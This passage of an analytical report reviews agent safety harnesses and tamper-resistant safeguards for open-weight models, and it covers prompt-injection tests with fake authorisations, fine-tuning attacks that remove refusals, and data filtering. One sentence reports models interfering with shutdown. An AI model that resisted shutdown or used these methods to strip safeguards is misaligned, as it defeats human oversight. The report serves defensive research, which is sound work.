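5. If the second model is uncertain, the harness asks it whether the action came from the user's wishes or from instructions that an attacker planted. If an attacker planted them, the harness blocks the action, restores the last checkpoint and moves the agent down one level.

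After five safe actions in a row, the agent moves back up one level, so it needs 20 safe actions to get from read-only to full powers.

In one test, the researchers planted a fake conversation in which the user authorised any deletion, then asked the agent to delete an important system folder. Without protection, the agent tried to delete it. With SafeHarness, the second model identified the authorisation as fake, and the harness rolled back and lowered the agent's level.

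This design is careful, but it would have been poorly suited to the two real incidents. It rolls back changes only when it detects an attack, and neither Replit nor PocketOS had an attacker. It can protect against an agent's mistake only by blocking the action beforehand. Its rules would probably have caught an ordinary command to drop a database. But PocketOS's agent deleted its data with a web request, which the rules could have scored as dangerous only if they included Railway's name for deleting a volume.

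Grading tools by risk is also hard when a single tool can do almost anything. An agent that can run commands can often use them to delete files or send data over the internet, even if the harness has withdrawn its "network" and "destructive" tools. SafeHarness checks for suspicious commands, but Lin and colleagues leave agents that write and run their own code to future work. For those agents, they suggest also restricting the files and network connections available to the whole environment.

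The rule for moving back up the levels is also somewhat questionable. The agent regains a level after five harmless file reads, even if the cause of the trouble remains. An aircraft's backup can safely return control early because its monitor is reliable. Returning control early may be less safe here because part of the monitor is a language model.

### The tests

Lin and colleagues tested agents on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 tasks designed to elicit unsafe behaviour. The right response to 63% of the tasks in the full set is to refuse. The researchers ran each task once without an attack and once with each of five kinds of attack, such as planted instructions in a web page or a fake conversation history. The agents used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, and all their tools were simulated.

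The table gives the share of runs in which the agent behaved unsafely, leaving out runs that failed before any safety decision came up. In the middle column, the agent had only a written safety policy in its prompt.

| Agent | No protection | Safety policy in the prompt | SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 51.2% | 40.7% | 28.7% |
| Agent with a critic | 45.0% | 31.9% | 26.3% |
| Agent that learns skills as it works | 62.0% | 54.2% | 39.2% |

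These figures are for the model's ordinary mode. In its reasoning mode, SafeHarness reduced unsafe behaviour by between 14 and 24 percentage points.

The improvement is large, but an agent that still behaves unsafely in more than a quarter of such tests is too unreliable to leave unsupervised with a live database. Attacks also explain only part of the problem. Without any attack, the unprotected single agent behaved unsafely in 47.7% of runs, and SafeHarness reduced this to 31.8%.

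Usefulness fell only slightly for two of the three designs. For the agent with a critic, the share of tasks that got a meaningful response fell from 86.5% to 77.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute this drop to blocked unsafe actions, but they don't report how many of the blocks were mistaken.

GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, was the second model inside SafeHarness and also graded the results. If it mistakes an unsafe action for a safe one, it may let the action through and then give the run a good grade. The true improvement could be smaller than reported.

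The tests also provide little evidence about recovery. The single agent had at most five steps per task, which left almost no room for a fault followed by five safe actions. The results therefore don't show whether an agent that has regained full powers behaves well over a long job.

### AGENTSAFE's read-only mode

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a similar safe mode as part of a broader set of rules for companies that use agents. When a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, the agent drops to read-only or search-only operation. The paper's example is a hospital agent that tries to open the records of patients outside a doctor's care. In safe mode, it can still look up medical guidelines and summarise the charts it is allowed to see, but it can't change data or send new queries.

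Unlike SafeHarness, AGENTSAFE also quarantines the tool or data source that caused the alarm, and keeps the agent on cautious settings until the company has completed a check. A check is slower than counting five safe actions, but it is a much better basis for restoring the agent's powers, because five harmless actions don't make a poisoned document safe.

A search-only mode can still leak private data if it allows web searches, because whoever runs the search engine receives the queries. For example, an agent could include a patient's name in one.

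Khan and colleagues present a plan for testing AGENTSAFE but no results. They suggest that a hospital might require the system to halt unauthorised access within 200 milliseconds, with 99.9% reliability. A company would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident of that reliability, so it would have to run each of the plan's 50 to 100 scenarios at least 30 times.

### Instructions and permissions

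Lemkin's eleven warnings were instructions. A language model reads instructions along with other text, such as error messages, old conversations and web pages, and its next action depends on all of it. It usually follows the instructions, but this isn't guaranteed. By contrast, a separate program checks permissions, and it doesn't take the agent's reasoning into account. If the database accepts only read requests from the agent, the agent can't delete the data even if it concludes that it should.

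The SafeHarness tests show that instructions are still worth having. The written safety policy cut the single agent's unsafe behaviour by about 10 points, more than either of the two filtering systems Lin and colleagues tested for comparison. But it failed badly where an attacker could add their own text. When the researchers planted a fake conversation history, the agent that learns skills behaved unsafely in 72% of runs without the policy and 77% with it. SafeHarness reduced the rate only to 56%. Because SafeHarness combines permissions with filters and a second model, the tests don't show how much the permissions alone contributed.

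In tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the mechanism that stops an agent should be outside its control too.

Withholding a permission from an agent protects data only if the agent can't reach a password or token that grants it, and a developer's computer may hold dozens of these. Crane never meant the PocketOS agent to have access to the live database, but a token that gave access was in a file the agent could read. Railway now offers agents a connection that the user approves in a browser, with short-lived tokens that never go into a file.

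## Making released model weights resist tampering after training

A developer that publishes a model's *weights* (its learned parameters) can't later withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies keep working whatever OpenAI does.

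Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out a separate classifier like Fable's, so only a safeguard inside the weights has a chance of surviving. But users can change the weights too. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. People usually do it for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model a law firm's vocabulary, but it can also remove a model's refusals. A model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, which uses general text. It learns to refuse during *post-training*, the later stages that shape its behaviour, and the refusals it learns there are shallow. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten harmful examples were enough to make a model answer harmful requests. According to Casper and colleagues, there are already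 thousands of fine-tuned models whose makers set out to disable the safeguards.

The developer can protect the model only before release. Attackers can then study the defence, try as often as they like in private, and share the result if a single attempt works. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make removal harder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim as making the work of removal closer to that of retraining the whole model than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

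### RepNoise and TAR

Two groups reported in 2024 that they had come much closer to this aim. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) starts from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves harmful abilities in the model and only teaches it not to use them. As a model processes a text, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. The paper's method, RepNoise, trains the model until its representations of harmful text resemble random noise, while preserving its performance on harmless text. An attacker who fine-tunes the model then has less information from which to recover the harmful abilities.

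Rosati and colleagues set four conditions for a good defence. It must resist attack, leave the model useful, work against harmful examples the defender never saw, and still allow harmless fine-tuning. The last condition matters because people often download open weights to adapt them.

Researchers tested RepNoise on a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using a classifier that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on harmful data raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the score after the same attacks was between 0.08 and 0.13, and the model's general knowledge hardly suffered. They also reported that stronger attacks defeated the method, and that it failed when the harmful questions came from a different collection.

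The other method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), rehearses the attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, began with a model that already had an ordinary safeguard, then repeated this cycle:

1. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, each of which adjusts the parameters slightly.
2. Measure how far the attacked model is from the result the defender wants, such as having no idea how to continue a dangerous text.
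3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. In the same adjustment, keep the original model's performance on harmless text close to what it was.

After 750 cycles, Llama 3 8B was tested on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. The table includes RMU, an earlier method for making a model "unlearn" a subject.

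| Model | Dangerous biology, before attack | Dangerous biology, average after attack | Other subjects, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

Fine-tuning brought back the knowledge that RMU had hidden, whereas TAR seemed to keep it hidden. However, TAR lowered the model's score on other subjects by almost 13 percentage points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, harmful requests still succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary model.

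### What happened on retesting

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the attacks on the two groups' released models, using the groups' own code and, at first, almost the same settings.

The RepNoise code presented the training examples in the same order every time, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training settings, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They also repeated three attacks from the original tests of TAR. Two of these had left the model with no dangerous knowledge that the test could detect, and the third had raised the model's score on that test to about 45%. This time, the most successful of five runs raised the score above 60% for each attack.

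The published figures were within the range of the new ones, so the original tests were accurate but too few. The number of tests matters a lot when an attacker can repeat an attack, because an attack that works only 30% of the time has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of working at least once in five attempts.

Averaging results across attacks can hide the same problem. TAR's first tests covered 28 attacks, most of them variations on one procedure. Both groups found that a common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute largely defeated TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks used it. Suppose 26 attacks leave the model at 25% and two bring it to 65%. The average is 27.9%, which looks like a successful defence, but an attacker would use one of the two that work. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and a later version claims resistance to hundreds.

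Qi and colleagues also found that, after training on harmless data, both models recovered much of the knowledge they had supposedly lost. A model can't learn dangerous biology from harmless data, so the knowledge must still have been in the models. Other unlearning methods have the same weakness. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, some of the best failed after fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples.

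TAR's first released model revealed some of its knowledge even without fine-tuning. The standard test checks only which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the usual chat format and read the full answers, the score rose from about 25% to over 45%. The developers released a second version without this flaw, but it was overly cautious about harmless biology questions, and existing copies of the first version remained unchanged.

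### Anchoring and self-destruction

Researchers have proposed many more defences since then. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen of them, twelve published since 2025, and finds two strategies. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can try to stop the model from being harmful or stop it from being capable.

*Anchoring* keeps harmful training from working. Twelve of the fifteen defences do this, including RepNoise and TAR. Ideally, the model would still refuse harmful requests after an attacker had trained it for days.

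*Self-destruction* defences let harmful training proceed but make it ruin the model's general abilities. CTRAP trains the model so that, after a harmful update, it answers ordinary conversation with a fixed error symbol. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so that further training to undo this behaviour also damages its ability to follow instructions.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a third self-destructing defence, SEAM. Each step of fine-tuning moves the model's parameters in the direction that reduces errors on the training data. SEAM shapes the model so that the direction for harmful data is roughly opposite to the direction for harmless data. Fine-tuning the model to give better harmful answers therefore makes its answers worse in general.

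A self-destructing model is designed so that harmful training makes it useless, which is its safe state. This makes the model tamper-responding, like the payment terminal that erases its keys. But the terminal has only one set of keys, whereas an attacker who ruins a model still has the original download. The attacker loses only one attempt and can start again with different settings.

Legitimate fine-tuning could also trigger the defence. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on poisoning cases, or a company that trains one to recognise abusive messages, uses data that looks harmful. If the defence can't distinguish this work from an attack, it will break their models.

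### The look-ahead loss

Training works by reducing a *loss*, a number that is higher when the model does worse. Many of these defences, including TAR and CTRAP, add a term for what an attacker might do next:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

Here θ stands for all the parameters of the model the developer will release. L_align(θ) is the ordinary part of the loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. The developer gets θ′ by fine-tuning θ on harmful data, as an attacker would. R(θ′) is a penalty that depends on how this attacked model behaves, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

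The choice of R determines the strategy. R is high for anchoring if the attacked model gives harmful answers, and for self-destruction if it still works on ordinary tasks.

Suppose model A has an ordinary loss of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.8. Model B is slightly worse in normal use, with a loss of 1.2, but its penalty is 0.3. If λ is 2, A's total is 2.6 and B's is 1.8, so training favours B. If λ is 0.2, A's total is 1.16 and B's is 1.26, so training favours A. A developer who wants more protection usually has to accept a less useful model, as the TAR results showed.

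The weakness is in θ′, which covers only the simulated attack. If that attack lasts 64 steps, the formula rewards good behaviour during those steps, but not at step 65 or step 3,000. Some defences simulate only one step. Tamirisa and colleagues saw a small version of the problem while developing TAR. With one penalty, the simulated attacker struggled for the first few steps and then quickly recovered. A different penalty fixed this within the 64 steps, but a real attacker can keep training beyond them.

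An aircraft's monitor keeps checking commands for the whole flight, but no monitor checks an attacker's training steps on a private computer.

Simulating longer attacks is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of compute because the defender has to repeat them throughout training. Running one 64-step attack in each of 750 cycles takes 48,000 steps. If each simulated attack lasted 3,375 steps, the total would be about 2.5 million steps, while a real attacker would need to run the 3,375 steps only once.

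*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* presents PATCHER, a method that needs less compute. It simulates a long attack, records how far each parameter moved, and reuses that record for many defensive updates. The paper also shows mathematically why simulating a longer attack helps. The defender's training signal only estimates the one needed to resist the real attack, and the bound on the error grows with the number of steps the real attack runs beyond the simulated one.

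On three sets of harmful requests, PATCHER reduced the success rate of attacks by 53% to 68% compared with the next best method. But all three results come from attacks that used the same training dataset. On one set of requests, PATCHER cut the success rate from 56% to 18% when the attacker used that dataset, but only from 76% to 71% when the attacker used another. The defender can't control which dataset an attacker uses. The main tests also used a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

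### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps training. They applied six of the fifteen defences to four open-weight models and attacked each defended model at three training settings, for a total of 72 runs. They measured the model at 21 points in each 3,375-step run. They attacked the undefended models in the same way for comparison.

The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a test in which a second language model grades how useful each answer would be to someone making a harmful request. A refusal scores 0, a specific and convincing answer scores 1, and vague or useless compliance scores low, so a model can't get a high score just by agreeing to help. They averaged the score over 1,000 harmful requests that they had not used in the attack.

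Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. The mean rise was 0.372, and individual rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Because the count of 72 includes any increase, however small, the comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. On Llama 3.1 at the most aggressive setting, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences had made almost no difference after three passes through the attacker's data.

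The results varied more on other models. The table shows four runs at the most aggressive setting and the model's average score on four multiple-choice tests of general ability.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
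| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

With Vaccine, an anchoring defence, the attacker ended up with a model that was more harmful and better at the tests. CTRAP is supposed to make the model collapse, but the model lost only about an eighth of its ability while becoming very harmful. With VAA on Qwen3, the attacker got little of value, because the model scored 0.255, which is about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions. VAA is an anchoring defence, but this result is close to what a self-destructing defence should produce.

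VAA on Zephyr is the only clear success, since harmfulness stayed low at all three settings. But even before any attack, the defended model scored more than a third lower on general ability than the undefended Zephyr, which scored 0.664, so few people would choose to download it.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with a single collection of harmful data, and did not test TAR, RepNoise or the other seven defences. A longer attack might also have broken VAA on Zephyr. They used a standard attack and didn't adapt it to any of the defences, but a real attacker could.

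### TamperBench

An attacker can also vary the method instead of training for longer. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering: two that fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six that fine-tuned it maliciously, and one that altered its internal representations while it ran. They tried about 40 settings for each pairing of model and method, or roughly 7,500 attempts in all. Five of the models had special defences, including TAR, and for these the researchers used the versions published by the defences' developers.

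The researchers combined the StrongREJECT score with the loss of capability on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5% after the attack. Without this rule, a search for the most harmful settings can select a model that is too damaged to be dangerous. When the researchers dropped the rule, for example, one Qwen3 model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

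For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 within the 10% limit. This score is the level reached under the worst attack the researchers found for each model, whereas the survey's 0.372 is the average rise under one fixed attack, so the two figures aren't comparable. The worst case is the better guide to what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker keeps only the best result.

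TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the same model without a defence. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored 45%. About 8 percentage points of this gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models. Four defences changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by 0.04 or less on two of the models. Two others reduced the Llama models' capability to below 10%, and the attacked models were still harmful. Most tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, but a few attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results, with scores between 0.86 and 0.93.

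### Protection against accidents

Qi and colleagues suggest that a defence too weak to stop attackers may still prevent accidents. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service can accidentally weaken its refusals. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data gave an undefended Llama 3 model an average harmfulness of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for one protected by a defence called CRL. These figures come from the most harmful of many settings, so most real accidents would probably do less damage.

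The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 steps and with only 2% harmful examples. This is roughly what might happen if some harmful material slipped into a company's training data. After this attack, an anchoring defence called Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. A version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on a third. The researchers had chosen the defences' settings to suit this weak attack, and the same models all scored at least 0.82 after the full-strength one.

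Some evidence supports the case for protection against accidents, but it is inconsistent. RepNoise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, although researchers had selected or designed those examples to weaken safeguards.

An honest company can also mix safety examples into its own fine-tuning data, test the model afterwards and run a separate filter. These measures don't require the original developer to release a less capable model to everyone. A built-in defence is most useful to small users who don't know that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. For them, even a partial defence may be worth having if it reduces capability only slightly.

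### Delay

The other argument for these defences is that they slow attackers down. Qi and colleagues compare them to household safes, some of which are certified to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Such a safe is useful even though a burglar with a whole night could open it. Certifying model defences in this way would be much better than making vague claims of durability, as long as the tests covered the methods that attackers use.

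But a 15-minute delay is valuable mainly because an alarm may bring the police in that time. An attack on downloaded weights sets off no alarm, and nobody could take the copy back anyway. The delays researchers have measured are also short. Hossain and colleagues report that, according to Casper and colleagues, developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most. Running that many steps on a small model probably takes only hours on rented hardware.

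Slowing down tampering still makes it more expensive. Suppose removing the safeguards from an undefended model costs €50. If a defence makes each attempt take 20 times as long and only one attempt in five works, the average cost of succeeding rises to €5,000. That would deter somebody acting out of curiosity, but not an organised group. Only one person has to pay, because everybody else can download the result, so the defence would have to deter the most determined person who is willing to share it.

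The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that AI is weakening another barrier, the engineering skill needed to remove a safeguard. If a model can supply that skill, an attacker needs only the computing time. This seems right, and it means that a tamper-resistance rating would have to be renewed as models improve.

Defences against fine-tuning also don't stop other kinds of attack. Kuo and colleagues found that attackers can get around both TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning. These attacks work because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters that knowledge out of the pretraining data to keep it out of the weights.

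## Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A model trained without material on a subject can reveal little about it, even after somebody removes the model's refusals. To test this for *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text without documents about dangerous biology. They then attacked these models, along with copies that they had protected after training. The experiment is close to a direct comparison between building a safeguard in and adding it later.

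### The filter

Pretraining data contains hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to check. The researchers designed a filter with two stages:

1. A program looks for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Meta's Llama 3.3 drew up the list from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused. A document with fewer than two of these words goes straight into the training data.
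2. A small AI classifier reads each remaining document and estimates how likely it is to contain dangerous knowledge. It discards the document if the estimate is above a threshold.

The word search takes very little computation and clears more than 90% of documents, so the classifier reads only the rest. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model with 6.9 billion parameters. The share should be smaller for larger models, because classifying a document takes the same computation whatever the model's size, while training on it takes more as the number of parameters grows. With ten times as many parameters and the same data, the share would be about 0.08%.

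In the main experiments, the researchers used the classifier less than this design suggests. For the first 500 billion *tokens* (pieces of words), they discarded everything the blocklist flagged because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The training data for the two filtered models differs only in the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialised text.

| Model | Documents removed, first stage | Documents removed, last stage |
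|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Strong filter (blocklist only) | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak filter (classifier used in the last stage) | 8.42% | 4.96% |

The last column shows how crude a blocklist is. Out of a million documents in the last stage, it would flag 93,600, and the classifier would clear nearly half of those (44,000). A word search can't distinguish a hospital leaflet that mentions two pathogens from a paper on making a virus more infectious.

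A pretraining filter runs only once, before training, so the model learns from any dangerous document the filter misses. By contrast, Anthropic could retrain Fable's biology classifier two months after release.

### Filtering compared with later protection

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology and the history of bioweapons. A model can do well on the standard version of this test without knowing the subject, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that never shows the model the options together, and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each one.

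The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they showed slightly more dangerous knowledge than models protected by *circuit breaking*, the best post-training defence in earlier tests. Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that dangerous text no longer triggers the same internal calculations. Both methods had at most a minor effect on general abilities.

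Filtering the training data and circuit breaking worked about equally well until the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking then quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology did not increase. In separate tests by Qi and colleagues, RepNoise and TAR also lost much of their effect after training on harmless data.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the documents they had used to draw up the blocklist. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which the researchers say is more than ten times what the best post-training defences can withstand.

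The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology. They had a Claude model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. They suspect that the false documents made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### What 10,000 steps would cost an attacker

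The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly €100 if each chip rents for €3 an hour. As the researchers admit, an attacker who can run a hundred steps can easily run several thousand.

They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material, because a model that never learned the knowledge has to be taught it, whereas a few examples can revive knowledge that is only hidden. The collection of documents and test questions they used cost its creators over $200,000 to make. An attacker would probably spend much less, since they could use published papers and wouldn't need the test questions. But choosing the right papers takes expertise, and people with that expertise have less need of the model.

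The researchers tested hostile fine-tuning in four runs with one set of documents, far fewer than TAR's developers tried, and they think better attacks on their own models probably exist. Filtering should still last longer than TAR did, because the result with Wikipedia articles fits the simple explanation that the filtered models lack the dangerous knowledge.

The models were also fairly weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the standard test, and they didn't train any of the models for conversation. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the general biology left in its training data.

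### Documents supplied by the user

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if it is given that information in a prompt. The researchers had a Claude model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then tested their own models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking was better at preventing this because it interferes with how the model processes dangerous text, wherever the text comes from.

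Using both methods together therefore protects against more kinds of attack than using either alone. But the researchers got past every defence they tested, including the combination, when they both fine-tuned the models and supplied the summaries.

The paper points out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves. This is fair if the person is a biologist, but a beginner may need someone to explain the document, and a software agent can also do the searching. Filtering is therefore most useful for knowledge that is hard to find or scattered over many sources.

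For a model on the developer's own servers, the same weakness could be an advantage. The developer could keep the dangerous facts in a separate database and open it only to vetted researchers. A thief who copied the model's parameters would also have to steal the database to get those facts, whereas Fable's parameters already contain them.

### When to introduce safety material

Developers can also teach a model about harmful text instead of deleting it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when this teaching should begin. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

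The material came from harmful web pages. A language model rewrote some of them to keep the useful facts and explain the dangers. It turned the worst pages into harmful requests followed by polite refusals. In some versions, the researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful text so that the model being trained would learn to associate the tag with such text.

Each model trained only on text already judged safe until the safety material was added. A developer who wants to start adding that material at 20% or 60% therefore still has to sort the data before training begins. None of the four schedules tests the common practice of pretraining on largely unfiltered text and dealing with safety afterwards.

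The warning tag makes it possible to generate answers more cautiously. Ordinarily, the models sampled each token from the ten most likely. A method called SafeBeam instead develops ten possible answers side by side and drops the half most likely to continue with the tag.

The table shows which starting point led to the fewest harmful answers.

| Test | Ordinary method | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | Start |
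| After training to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | Start |
| After further training on school maths | About 20% | Start |
| Against text tuned to break the model's refusals | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Right after pretraining, the model that had seen only safe text gave the most harmful answers under the ordinary method. The timing mattered most after the maths training, which resembles a company adapting a model for its own use. SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because it depends on the model recognising the tag, but this doesn't explain the last row, which surprised the researchers.

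The paper summarises its results as support for starting early. Starting early is better than never starting, but the table doesn't show a single best time to start. The schedules also differ in how much safety material the model sees. A model that started at the beginning had safety material mixed in throughout all 600 billion tokens, while one that started at 60% had it in only the last 240 billion. The later start may have helped because the model learned from ordinary text first, or because it saw less safety material.

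Starting early didn't make the models refuse many more harmless requests. They refused slightly fewer with the ordinary method and slightly more with SafeBeam, though the answers they did give with SafeBeam were more helpful.

### Lacking knowledge and refusing to help

The two papers seem to disagree because they measure different things. *Deep Ignorance* measures whether a model knows certain facts, and removing dangerous text made models safer by that measure. Sam and colleagues measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and they got their worst base model by training only on safe text.

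A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still be willing to help. If somebody asks it how to make a virus more infectious, it may agree and then write nonsense. Filtering the training data can't stop a model from writing threatening letters without removing much of the language, because a model that can write a polite letter already has the words for a threatening one. The model has to learn to refuse those requests.

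*Deep Ignorance* offers a similar explanation. Facts about a particular pathogen come from a small number of documents, so deleting those documents can keep the model from learning them. Rudeness and readiness to obey don't depend on precise facts. To look into this, the researchers attacked models from an earlier project that had filtered out toxic text. Those models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

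This explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis, because the experiments used different models, data and tests. If it is right, developers should delete narrow technical knowledge and keep examples of bad behaviour, clearly labelled as bad. Sam and colleagues accept that their method would need additions to address biological weapons or hacking.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried removing dangerous material from the training of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. The model builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

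*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot's model became steadily better at hacking as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the text used midway through training and to security tasks in *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets a score. The company removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot then compared the resulting model with a version trained without the cuts. In its test, a model gets a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

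| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over the old one. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot was unusually open in publishing both figures, but a model that solves 81% of these tasks is still very good at hacking.

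The timing of the cuts may explain the small effect. On its Kimi website, Moonshot calls the new model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so the cuts came after the original pretraining and couldn't remove what the model had already learned. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology, because a model that has learned how programs use memory can work out many attacks that weren't in its training data. Moonshot didn't retrain the model from scratch, so its comparison can't separate these explanations.

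An outside test supports the view that the cuts were too small to matter much. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests in which the released model attacked simulated company networks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. That difference could easily be due to chance. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so a real company might be harder to break into.

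Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't have to modify or trick it. It also had most of the ability.

Moonshot's stated aim was only that its open weights not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). It probably met that aim. Mythos 5 had come out five months before Kimi's weights, and two OpenAI models had already broken into the institute's hardest network, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could do. But that aim doesn't account for who can use each model, since anybody can download Kimi, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted customers.

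### Changing the list after training

A developer who filters the training data has to decide what is dangerous before training, and may get it wrong. Martin reports that on 8 December 2026 Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, after reports of pressure from the US National Security Agency. A company that hosts its model can add a rule like this to its classifiers, but a company that relied on filtering would have had to foresee the problem before training or train the model again.

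Retraining takes a lot of compute even for small models. Each of Sam and colleagues' pretraining runs used 32 Nvidia H100 chips for six to seven days, or about 5,000 chip-hours, while fine-tuning one of the models took at most 16 chip-hours. A developer who changed the list 60% of the way through pretraining and started again would waste about 3,000 chip-hours, and more for a larger model.

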